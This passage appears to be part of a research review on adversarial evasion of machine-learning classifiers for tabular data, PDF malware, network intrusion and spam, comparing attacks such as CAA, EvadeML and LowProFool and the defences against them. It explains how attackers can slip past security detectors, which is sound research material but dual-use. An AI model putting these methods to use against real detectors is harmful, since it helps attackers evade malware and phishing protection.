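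The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then tries MOEVA on the inputs where CAPGD failed. MOEVA is a slower genetic search that mutates and recombines candidate rows. Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on five neural networks and four datasets, with an L2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only rows from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans, and counted any output that broke a rule as a failed attack. The table gives the robust accuracy of one network, TabNet, as a percentage of those rows. CPGD is an earlier gradient attack that also uses penalties.

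| Data | Rules linking features | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 14, linear | 93.4 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| Loans | Non-linear | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Intensive-care patients | 30, linear | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnet traffic | 360, linear | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gradient attacks failed against all five networks on botnet traffic, which has the most rules. But the genetic search evaded TabNet on every row, so the gradient attacks' failure didn't show that the networks were robust. TabTransformer and STG resisted CAA completely, even when the search ran for ten times as many iterations. RLN kept 94.0% accuracy at the normal setting, but its accuracy fell to zero with the longer search.

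Adversarial training helped some networks much more than others. It raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy on phishing addresses from 8.9% to 56.7%, but raised the VIME network's on loans only from 2.4% to 10.4%. It also reduced TabNet's accuracy on rejected loans to 0.0%, even without an attack. Each test used rows from a single class, so a network that assigned every row to that class would score 100%. TabNet's rise from 11.0% to 91.8% on phishing addresses is therefore hard to interpret without its error rate on legitimate ones.

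*TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for the robustness of deep learning on tabular data, uses CAA as its attack. An altered row that obeys the rules is more credible, but a web address or network connection with those features may not exist.

### Repairing the vector after the attack

A simpler method is to run an ordinary attack and correct the rule violations afterwards. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) did this with a neural network and four datasets of network traffic. Their rules require, for instance, that the longest packet is at least as long as the average one, and that TCP-specific fields are zero in traffic that doesn't use TCP.

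At a budget of ε = 0.1, repair cut the success rate of FGSM from 63.7% to 51.5% and that of PGD from 74.6% to 58.8%. These rates are percentages of the inputs that the network had classified correctly before the attack. Averaged over all tested budgets, the relative reduction was 9.7% for FGSM and 14.9% for PGD.

More than half of the attacked inputs therefore still evaded the network at ε = 0.1, even though neither attack had accounted for the repair. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave attacks that search only among valid rows to future work. Such attacks might well succeed more often, as the capped L1 attacks on images did when they applied the cap throughout the search.

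The repaired rows may also exceed the budget, because the repair step doesn't limit their distance from the original. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not try to reconstruct real traffic from the rows, so it is unknown what share of them an attacker could send.

### Hardening PDF detectors against working files

Adversarial training takes much less work when the defender alters feature vectors instead of files. But a detector trained on altered vectors may not stop an attacker who has to produce working files.

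*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested this on four detectors of malicious PDFs, all support vector machines with an RBF kernel. SL2013 and Hidost are structure-based, meaning each feature records whether a certain path exists in the file's tree of objects. PDFRate-R and PDFRate-B are content-based and use properties such as the file's size and how often certain keywords occur. PDFRate-R uses the actual values, while PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero.

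The tests of the detectors used EvadeML, a realisable attack, meaning one that produces working files. EvadeML edits a malicious PDF at random over many generations, favouring versions that the detector scores as more benign. It runs the versions in a sandbox, an isolated test system, to check that they still behave maliciously. It needs no knowledge of the detector beyond its scores.

Their feature-space attack instead edits the vector directly and minimises

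f(x) + λ × ‖x − x⁰‖²

where f is the detector's score, x⁰ is the original vector and λ sets the cost of changes. It improves one randomly chosen feature at a time and repeats the search from several starting points. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Attack the detector, using either EvadeML or the feature-space attack.
2. Add the successful evasions to the training data and retrain.
3. Repeat until the attack finds no new evasions or reaches a set number of rounds.
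4. Run EvadeML against the hardened detector on 100 malicious PDFs kept for testing.

The table gives the percentage of those 100 files for which EvadeML failed. The last column shows a modified feature-space attack, which the next subsection explains.

| Detector | Features | Not hardened | Hardened with EvadeML | Hardened in feature space | Hardened with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
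| SL2013 | 6,087, structure | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 961, structure | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate-R | 135, content | 2 | 96 | 100 | Not applicable |
| PDFRate-B | 135, content | 100 | Not needed | 100 | 100 |

Hardening in feature space left the structure-based detectors open to about a third of the attacks, but it fully protected PDFRate-R. It also made Hidost and PDFRate-R catch noticeably fewer ordinary malicious files when the threshold was set to flag very few benign ones.

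PDFRate-B resisted EvadeML completely without any hardening, which surprised Tong and colleagues. It uses the same 135 features as PDFRate-R, so the difference in resistance comes from recording only whether each value is zero. An attacker who raises a count that is already above zero does not change the classifier's input.

### Conserved features

The feature-space attack can delete any feature, including those a malicious file needs to work. A PDF that attacks its reader through a script must contain the script and something that runs it. Vectors without these features may pass as benign, but they don't correspond to working attacks, and training on them probably makes the detector rely less on its most dependable evidence.

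Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the file's malicious function. To find such features, they removed or replaced parts of malicious files one at a time and used the sandbox to see whether the files still worked. Whether a feature is essential can vary from file to file, so they dropped any feature that was unnecessary in at least three times as many files as it was essential in. That left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. The definition covers only yes-or-no features, so it doesn't apply to PDFRate-R.

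They then repeated the hardening but stopped the feature-space attack from changing the conserved features. Resistance to EvadeML rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. The detectors also lost less accuracy on ordinary files than they had with the unrestricted attack. Fixing only the features that involve JavaScript, as an expert might have done, gave 100% resistance for SL2013 but only 53% for Hidost, so the choice of fixed features can matter a great deal.

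Statistical feature selection did not find the conserved features. Tong and colleagues trained linear versions of the detectors with an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, and raised the penalty until as many features remained as there were conserved ones:

| Detector | Conserved features | Found among the same number of selected features | Features selected before all were included |
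|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 8 | 3 | 510 |
| Hidost | 7 | 3 | 154 |
| PDFRate-B | 4 | 1 | 83 |

EvadeML easily evaded a detector built on the eight features that the penalty selected for SL2013. Statistical selection picks features that separate the classes in existing data, and some of these do so only because attackers were careless. Malicious PDFs often lack an author's name, for example, but an attacker can easily add one. Conversely, a feature that a malicious file needs may also be common in benign files, so it does little to separate the two classes.

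A version of SL2013 with only its eight conserved features resisted EvadeML on all 100 files, but it made too many errors for practical use. With the threshold set to flag 4% of benign files, it missed 11% of ordinary malicious ones.

Tong and colleagues also tested the hardened detectors against other attacks, including MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add. MalGAN succeeded on every file against most of the detectors hardened with EvadeML, but evaded none of those hardened in feature space with conserved features fixed. It produced feature vectors, not files, though adding the corresponding objects to a file should be straightforward.

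Another attack hid the conserved features from the detector by exploiting a bug in PDFRate's feature extractor. A PDFRate-B that used only conserved features caught none of the altered files, but the version hardened with a feature-space attack that left those features unchanged still caught 98%. Hardening with a realistic attack can thus produce a detector that resists only that attack, while a feature-space attack with a few well-chosen limits may cover more of what an attacker could do. The evidence comes from one file format and 100 test files, so small differences between detectors mean little.

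### When unrealistic training examples are enough

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. Realistic attacks in their study took 3.8 to 22,650 times as long per example as unrealistic ones, so a defender would save a lot of computation if the unrealistic ones worked as well.

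For text, the realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one, DeepWordBug, introduces misspellings. For botnet traffic, the realistic attack, FENCE, changes related features together, while the unrealistic one, PGD, changes them independently. For malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, edits program files and checks in a sandbox that they still work, while PGD changes only the feature vector. The table gives the percentage of realistic adversarial examples that each model classified correctly.

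| Task | Realistic attack | No hardening | Hardened with unrealistic examples | Hardened with realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

None of the PGD examples for botnet traffic obeyed the rules for valid traffic, yet they protected the detector as well as the realistic ones did. For malware, PGD examples gave almost no protection. Replacing PGD with a genetic attack that obeyed the known feature-space rules gave an accuracy of 75.8%, slightly below the unhardened model's. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 didn't help either.

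Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the perturbations. On botnet traffic, the realistic and unrealistic attacks moved inputs in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). Both changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature. On malware, the similarity was only 0.39. PGD changed nearly all of the 24,222 features a little, while AIMED changed a smaller, different set, many related to the system functions a program imports.

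In the malware comparison, AIMED and PGD also differ in ways unrelated to realism. AIMED's perturbations were about 2,000 times as large as PGD's, relative to the distance to the nearest benign program. The detector was a random forest, so Dyrmishi and colleagues had to generate the PGD examples on a separate neural network. Larger feature-space changes, or changes aimed at the forest itself, might have protected it better.

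The text results also show that Tong and colleagues' warning about hardening with a single realistic attack does not always apply. Models trained on TextFooler's examples also became more resistant to PWWS, another attack that replaces words with synonyms. TextFooler and PWWS make similar changes, whereas MalGAN's changes differ from EvadeML's.

### What real attackers do

Some researchers doubt that evasion attacks on network intrusion detectors are practical. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that outsiders normally see neither the detector's scores nor its decisions, so an attack based on queries gets no feedback. An attacker can still make changes blindly or train a surrogate model on similar traffic, but the changes must survive feature extraction and preprocessing, and the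 traffic must still serve its original purpose.

The target may also change in the meantime, because network traffic changes over time and operators have to retrain their detectors on recent data. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, continuous retraining made gradient attacks less effective even though the new data contained no adversarial examples.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes a similar position, citing Apruzzese and colleagues as finding no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It considers simple, blind changes the most practical attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy agree that attacks without queries are the most practical, but add that blind changes give inconsistent results.

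These arguments depend on the attacker's lack of access, so they are much weaker for a detector that returns a score to anyone who submits a file. They also concern sophisticated attacks more than evasion in general. Apruzzese and colleagues summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". In the phishing pages they examined, attackers instead made simple image edits that required no knowledge of the model. Because the attackers edited the page itself, they had no inverse mapping to solve.

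*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker who doesn't compute gradients could follow nearly the same procedure as a gradient attack, picking candidate changes at random and keeping the best. EvadeML does something similar with PDFs, and it evaded the unhardened Hidost and PDFRate-R on 98 of 100 files.

It is harder to establish how often real attackers succeed. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial pages only among samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. This excluded pages that the detector confidently accepted as legitimate, so the study can't show how many attacks succeeded completely.

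## Perturbation size and the risk of detection

Most attacks keep the perturbation small on the assumption that people and detectors are less likely to notice a smaller change. This assumption comes from research on images, where all pixels share one scale and a person can compare two pictures at a glance. For a medical record or a loan application, the size of a change can be a poor guide to whether anyone notices it.

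### When size misleads

Suppose a hospital record lists a height of 1.80 m, a weight of 81 kg and a body mass index (BMI) of 25.0. BMI is weight divided by height squared. If an attacker lowers only the BMI, to 24.5, she changes one feature by 2%, but the values become inconsistent, which a simple calculation reveals. If she lowers the weight to 60 kg and the BMI to 18.5, the change is larger in every norm, but the values remain consistent.

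Categories cause a similar problem. Software often stores a category as a row of zeros with a single 1 (one-hot encoding). Switching between any two categories, such as from "married" to "single", is then a change of √2 in L2 distance. Moving only 0.3 from one entry to the other is a smaller change, but the resulting values, 0.7 for "married" and 0.3 for "single", don't describe any real person.

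A large change can also be invisible. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel flips. That is the largest possible change in every norm, but a viewer sees the same stripes. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2018 study by Sharif and colleagues, who found that rotated copies of an image look almost the same to people but can be far apart in these norms. The HTML that Gressel and colleagues added to phishing pages likewise changed the features without changing the pages' appearance.

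Itzhakev and colleagues argue that L2 and L∞ are meaningful for tabular data only if all features are numeric and share a scale. They consider L0, the number of changed features, more useful because it reflects how hard the changes are to make in practice.

### Three kinds of detection

Whether a change is detectable depends on who or what is checking:

- **A human:** the share of altered inputs that a reviewer picks out. This depends on what the reviewer sees, which may be the finished web page, the whole record or only a few fields.
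- **A statistical test:** the share that a test flags as unusual compared with ordinary data. The test needs no examples of attacks.
- **A second classifier:** the share that a model flags after training on both altered and unaltered inputs. Some systems instead give the main classifier the option to reject an input.

All three figures need a false positive rate beside them, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack.

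Many statistical tests use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how features vary together:

D(x) = √((x − μ) V⁻¹ (x − μ)ᵀ)

Here μ is the average record and V is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features are correlated. Suppose height and arm span have a correlation of 0.9. A person one standard deviation above average in both has a distance of 1.03. A person one standard deviation above average in height but one below in arm span has a distance of 4.47, although both are equally far from the average in L2. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of people have a distance below 2.45, so a test with that threshold flags only the second person.

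### TabAttackBench

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, compared attacks on tabular data by success rate and by four measures of how noticeable the changes are. With x for the original row and x′ for the altered one, the measures are:

- **Proximity:** ‖x′ − x‖₂, the Euclidean length of the change.
- **Sparsity:** ‖x′ − x‖₀, the number of changed features, often given as a share of all features.
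- **Deviation:** √((x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ), a Mahalanobis distance. A row is an outlier if this exceeds √χ², where χ² is the critical value of the chi-squared distribution for the number of features.
- **Sensitivity:** Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / sᵢ, where sᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i. Changes to features that normally vary little raise it most.

Lower values mean a less noticeable change. Deviation is described as distance from the data distribution, but the printed formula measures distance from the original row. If the calculations follow the formula, an "outlier" is an unusually large change, not necessarily an unusual record.

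The benchmark covers 11 datasets, from 569 breast cancer samples to a million particle collisions (Higgs). Three of them include categorical features. The four models are logistic regression, a multi-layer perceptron and two transformers, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. Three of the five attacks measure perturbation size with the L∞ norm: FGSM, PGD and BIM, which is similar to PGD but has no random start. The other two, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, use the L2 norm. DeepFool treats the model as linear near the input, takes the shortest step to the estimated boundary, and repeats this until the predicted label changes. All five attacks assume the attacker has perfect knowledge of the model.

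The L∞ attacks generally succeeded more often, but the L2 attacks stayed closer to the original rows and produced fewer outliers. The table gives the percentage of altered rows that counted as outliers, as a range across the four models.

| Dataset | L∞ attacks | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | Near 100 | 14–34 | 20–46 |
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 100 | 6–9 | 22–51 |
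| Electricity (market prices) | 60–88 | 2–9 | 12–39 |
| house_16H (housing) | Near 100 | 36–65 | 38–74 |

On the breast cancer data, even the L2 attacks produced outliers 67% to 93% of the time. The L∞ attacks also changed more features, about 80% to 100% of them on most of the numeric datasets. On MiniBooNE, which has 50 features, Carlini-Wagner changed only 5% to 28% of them.

The budgets explain part of the difference. The standard budget was 0.3 for the L∞ attacks and 1 for the L2 attacks, with numeric features scaled to between 0 and 1. Changing d features by 0.3 each gives an L2 length of 0.3√d, which is more than 1 for eight of the 11 datasets, so the L∞ attacks could make larger changes there. Some tests apparently used an L∞ budget above 0.3. On Adult, which has 105 features after encoding, a budget of 0.3 allows an L2 length of at most 3.07, but PGD's changes averaged 4.42 against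 the perceptron. The appendix lists a budget of 1 for that combination.

The Carlini-Wagner attack often failed, possibly because it had only ten optimisation steps in each round of its search. The success rate counts every misclassified row, including those the model got wrong before the attack. Logistic regression misclassified 36% of the Higgs rows before any attack.

He, Ouyang and colleagues combine the four measures into one score and conclude that DeepFool best balances success and concealment. They chose a harmonic mean so that a poor result on one measure would stand out. But low values are good here, and a harmonic mean is most sensitive to its lowest value, so a single good result can produce a good score even when the other three are poor. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.01, 1, 1 and 1 is about 0.04. The separate measures are therefore more informative than the combined score.

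### Attacks that stay close to the data

Real records occupy only a small part of the feature space, because their features depend on one another. Researchers call this region the data manifold. An on-manifold attack looks for altered records inside it. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, do this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. One of them, the encoder, compresses a record into a short code, here 8 or 16 numbers, and the other, the decoder, turns the code back into a record. The attack works as follows:

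1. Train the VAE on ordinary records.
2. Encode the record to be altered as a code z.
3. Search for a small change δ such that the target misclassifies the record decoded from z + δ.
4. Output that decoded record.

The search minimises the Carlini-Wagner penalty plus the squared L2 length of δ. It limits the size of the change in the code rather than in the features, and relies on the decoder to produce realistic combinations of values.

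The table compares the attack with ordinary PGD (L∞ budget of 0.5) on a multi-layer perceptron. All figures are percentages. "Combined" is the success rate multiplied by the share of altered records that were not outliers.

| Dataset | PGD: success | Outliers | Combined | VAE attack: success | Outliers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 | 51.0 | 16.5 | 42.6 |
| Phishing | 96.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 17.8 | 80.6 |
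| German credit | 89.5 | 21.3 | 70.4 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Electricity | 62.6 | 0.0 | 62.6 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 77.8 |
| PenDigits | 85.4 | 0.5 | 85.0 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 85.8 |
| Covertype | 95.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 36.1 | 56.7 |

The VAE attack had the clearest advantage on Phishing and Covertype, where all of PGD's altered records were outliers. On Electricity and PenDigits, PGD produced almost no outliers, so the VAE attack could improve little on it. On German credit, which has only 1,000 records, the VAE reproduced 74% of category values correctly, and the attack rarely succeeded.

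The outlier test probably favours the VAE attack, because it measures distances between the VAE's own codes, and the attack penalises large changes to those codes. A detector that examined the features directly might flag more of the records. The test as printed is also lenient, because it compares the Mahalanobis distance with the chi-squared value instead of its square root. For a 16-number code, this raises the threshold from 5.1 to 26.3.

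The attack doesn't keep the number of changed features low, either. On the Adult dataset, it changed an average of 4.7 of the 12 features. Adding an L1 penalty reduced its success rate from 51% to 29% but left the number of changed features almost the same.

### Keeping features consistent

Itzhakev and colleagues use a simpler method for features that depend on others. Before the attack, they train a regression model to predict each dependent feature from the rest of the record. Whenever the attack changes a feature, the models recalculate the dependent ones. The attacker doesn't need the exact formula, but she has to know which features are dependent, and the method doesn't handle circular dependencies.

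They applied this step to four features in a dataset of 83,978 intensive-care patients: two components of an illness severity score, and the highest and lowest readings of a blood pressure measurement. All the reported attacks on this dataset include the step, so comparing them doesn't show how much it helps.

To measure detection, they trained a separate anomaly detector on the ordinary records of each class, and checked each altered record against the class the target classifier now assigned to it. A rejected loan application may look normal among rejected applications but odd among approved ones. One detector was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags records that take few splits to separate from the rest. The false positive rate was between 0.07% and 4.99%, depending on the dataset and class.

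The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that the isolation forest flagged. The two surrogate attacks differ only in whether they pick features at random or by SHAP importance. The ranges cover the four tree-based target models and the different importance rankings.

| Attack | Hateful Twitter users | Intensive-care patients | Video transmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 100 | 95–97 | Up to 20–25 |
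| HopSkipJump | About 50 or less | 20–30 | Slightly lower |
| Surrogate, random features | 14–29 | 50–65 | Near 0 |
| Surrogate, important features | 0–20 | Below 30 | Near 0 |

Perturbation size mattered to some extent. On the Twitter data, the two query attacks changed about 103 of 115 features, while the surrogate attacks changed about 7. The detector caught the query attacks more often. But HopSkipJump was much harder to detect than the Boundary Attack, although both changed most of the features. A second detector, an autoencoder, also flagged some attacks with very small L2 changes.

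Comparing random with important features also tests the importance rankings, which the studies of FIGA and similar attacks do not do. On the Twitter data, the attack fooled both the surrogate and the target on 2.7% to 13.7% of records with random features, and on 20.3% to 85.7% with important ones. On the intensive-care data, it fooled both on 8.2% to 21.4% of records with random features and 16.1% to 48.9% with important ones. On the video data, where the attacker could change only nine features, the attack succeeded about half the time with either kind of feature. The number of changed features varied, because each attack continued until it fooled the surrogate or ran out of features. The detection rates for random features on Twitter are also uncertain, since they come from only 5 to 25 successful attacks per target.

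Different detectors catch different attacks. Itzhakev and colleagues also flagged any record with a SHAP value outside the range seen in training for its assigned class. In one test on the video data, this SHAP test caught 90.3% of successful attacks, while the isolation forest caught almost none. On the Twitter data, the isolation forest caught all of the Boundary Attack's records against XGBoost, but the SHAP test caught only 26.4%. Some new, unaltered records would also fall outside the training range, so the SHAP test's false positive rate needs to be measured separately.

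### Should an attacker avoid important features?

Ballet and colleagues argue that an attacker should avoid the features that a human expert would check. In their example, a bank customer wants a loan that a model would refuse. A loan officer will probably check the customer's income but not the number of pets, so misstating the number of pets is safer, even if the change has to be larger.

Their attack, LowProFool, minimises

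loss(x + r, t) + λ × ‖v ⊙ r‖

where r is the perturbation, t is the class the attacker wants, and v contains a weight for each feature, which is higher if an expert is more likely to check it. The symbol ⊙ means that each change is multiplied by its feature's weight. Suppose income has a weight of 0.9 and pets a weight of 0.1. Changing income by 1 unit then counts as 0.9, while changing pets by 5 units counts as only 0.5.

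LowProFool succeeded on almost 95% of records in three of four credit datasets and on 86% in the fourth, while DeepFool succeeded on almost all records. LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in L2 norm, but smaller when weighted using each feature's correlation with the label. This shows that the attack can move its changes to low-weight features, but not that people would miss them, because the weights weren't based on what loan officers check.

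FIGA, the attack by Gressel and colleagues, does the opposite and changes the most important features. The two attacks involve different observers. A loan officer sees the same fields that the model uses. In FIGA's tests on feature vectors, the classifier is the only check. On real phishing pages, the human observer is the intended victim, who sees the page but not the features computed from its code, and so has no reason to look harder at the features that are important to the classifier.

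LowProFool also requires the model to rely on features that the expert considers unimportant. If the model gives no weight to pets, or the bank removes that feature, the customer has to lie about something the loan officer is more likely to check.

A statistical test may detect changes that an expert would overlook. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) found LowProFool more noticeable overall than DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner on four quantitative measures. LowProFool, like FGSM and PGD, tended to make larger changes to features that normally vary little. This doesn't contradict the argument about loan officers, but it suggests that hiding changes from them can make a record easier for software to detect. Itzhakev and colleagues found in their tests that attacks on important features were mostly harder for the anomaly detectors to catch than attacks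 on random ones. They also object that even a few changes to features the expert ignores can make a record inconsistent.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. This limits how much easier it can be to detect an altered input than to classify it correctly.

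The proof has two premises. First, the measure of perturbation size must be a metric. In particular, it must obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Second, the detector, which either labels an input or rejects it, must be robust on the original input x. That is, it must label x correctly and must either reject or correctly label every input within ε of x.

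Now suppose that an attacker changes x by at most ε/2, producing x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Output the detector's label for that input.

The detector never gives a wrong label to an input within ε of x, and x̂ is within that distance, so any label it gives in step 1 is correct. If it rejects x̂, the search in step 2 must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different input, x′, but by the triangle inequality x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for x′ is also correct.

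The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a slow detector robust at ε, although this detector may reject more unaltered inputs.

The result can be used to check claims about detectors. If a detector has a robust accuracy of 75% at ε, a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 75% at ε/2 must exist. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. The table gives five of the claims. An altered input counts as a success for the detector if the detector rejects it or labels it correctly.

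| Data, norm and ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2, 8.9 | At least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 2/255 | At least 30% | 55% |

The claim in the first row can't be right. As Tramèr points out, a typical MNIST image has a neighbour showing another digit at an L2 distance far below 8.9, so an attacker allowed a perturbation of 8.9 could turn one digit into another.

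The other high claims could in principle be correct, since the classifier they imply can be slow. Tramèr considers this unlikely because that classifier uses no more training data than the detector and only takes longer to make a prediction. Evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. The claims are more likely high because most of the designers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against adaptive attacks, which take the detector into account. Later attacks broke many of the detectors.

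Certified defences have proven robustness, and their results agree closely with the theory. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

The theorem doesn't cover every kind of attack. A sticker-like patch on an image is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and this measure violates the triangle inequality. The proof also doesn't carry over directly to an attacker who can only add words, because the search in step 2 may find a message that lacks some of the original words. A detector built to resist additions offers no guarantee for that message.

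## Whether fewer features make a classifier easier to evade

Designers often cut the number of features to make a classifier faster, easier to interpret or less prone to overfitting (learning accidents of the training data). Studies disagree about how this affects evasion. Some found that an attacker needs fewer changes when the classifier uses fewer features, while others found that she needs larger changes. Much of the disagreement depends on which norm measures the attacker's budget and whether the researchers divide the size of a change by the number of features.

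### The case for keeping many features

If a classifier uses only a few features, each tends to have a large effect on the score, so an attacker can evade it with a few changes. A spammer has to change more words to evade a filter whose score depends on thousands of them.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, compared eight spam filters, trained on 10,000 emails from the public TREC 2007 collection and tested on the next 10,000. Four were linear support vector machines and four used logistic regression. Within each type, one filter used the 1,000 words with the highest information gain, and the others used the top 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000.

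The attacker knew every weight and could change up to a set number of words in each spam message. Because the features recorded only whether a word was present, the best attack was to go through the words from largest weight to smallest, adding those typical of legitimate mail and disguising those typical of spam.

Before the attack, all eight filters performed almost equally well, so a designer comparing only their ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to prefer a large vocabulary. Under attack, logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every limit on word changes. But a support vector machine with the same 20,000 words did worse, so the number of features can't fully explain the result. All the filters failed completely once the attacker could change 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter.

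Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, give another reason to keep features. An attacker can often replace a feature that the classifier uses with one that it doesn't. A spammer can write "cash" for "money", or misspell "clearance" as "claerance", and still be understood. If the spammer changes "prize" to "award" and all three uses of "free" to "complimentary" in the message to the toy filter, the score falls from 8 to −1 and the message keeps its meaning. If the filter also counted these synonyms, with similar weights, the substitution wouldn't help the spammer.

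Earlier models charged the attacker for every feature she changed:

Σ aᵢ × |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

where aᵢ is the importance of feature i to her. Li and Vorobeychik charge her less for replacing a feature with an equivalent one. In simulated attacks on filters for the Enron emails, a public collection, this made evasion much cheaper, and the saving grew with the number of equivalents.

They then trained four types of classifier on these emails, using between 5 and 1,000 words. The simulated attacker had a limited number of queries and a limited total cost, and sent her original message if she found no way past the filter within those limits. Reaching the lowest error usually took more words with an attacker than without one, whether or not she could substitute words. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error.

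### The case for using few features

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) argue in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* that using fewer features can make a classifier harder to evade. They hold that attackers can evade a classifier where its learned boundary differs from the true boundary between the classes. A more complex model needs more training data, so when data is limited, extra features increase this mismatch and give attackers more weak points.

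They illustrate this with two classes that differ only in feature 1, which averages 2 in one class and 4 in the other. Feature 2 averages 3 in both classes and is pure noise. With ten training points per class, a support vector machine trained on both features learned a tilted boundary because it fitted chance patterns in feature 2. An attacker could then push an input towards the wrong class by changing feature 2. A support vector machine trained on feature 1 alone came much closer to the true boundary.

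Bao and colleagues also object that earlier studies measured security by the total number of changes, not the proportion of features changed. Changing 10 features out of 20 is proportionally much larger than changing 20 out of 1,000. Biggio, Fumera and Roli compared totals, as did Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments also suggested that feature selection weakens a classifier.

### Two classifiers with the same score

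A small example shows how both sides can be right. Classifier A has the weights (2, 2, 2, 2) and classifier B has (4, 0, 0, 0), so B uses only one feature. Both give a certain input a score of 2. The dual-norm formula gives the smallest change that brings each score to zero:

| Attacker's norm | Cost of evading A (four features) | Cost of evading B (one feature) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
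| L∞ | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With an L1 budget, A is twice as hard to evade as B, because no single feature in A has much effect. With an L∞ budget, B is twice as hard to evade as A, because the attacker can change all four of A's features at once. With an L2 budget, the two are equally hard to evade.

The same reasoning applies to the noisy feature in Bao and colleagues' example. A small weight on that feature helps an L∞ attacker, who can change it without increasing the size of her perturbation, but not an L1 attacker, who gains more by changing only feature 1.

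### What each kind of regularisation protects against

A designer can use regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights during training, to influence how a classifier distributes its weights. In 2009, Huan Xu and colleagues proved that training a support vector machine with such a penalty is equivalent to preparing it for the worst possible change to the training data.

These machines minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × g(x)), where y is +1 for a malicious input and −1 for a legitimate one. The loss is zero if the input is on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of at least 1. Now suppose that an adversary can shift the training examples, as long as the sizes of all the shifts add up to no more than c. Shifting an example by uᵢ changes its score by w·uᵢ, which is at most the size of uᵢ multiplied by the size of w in the dual norm. All the shifts together can therefore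 add at most c × ‖w‖ to the total loss. Preparing for the worst case means minimising

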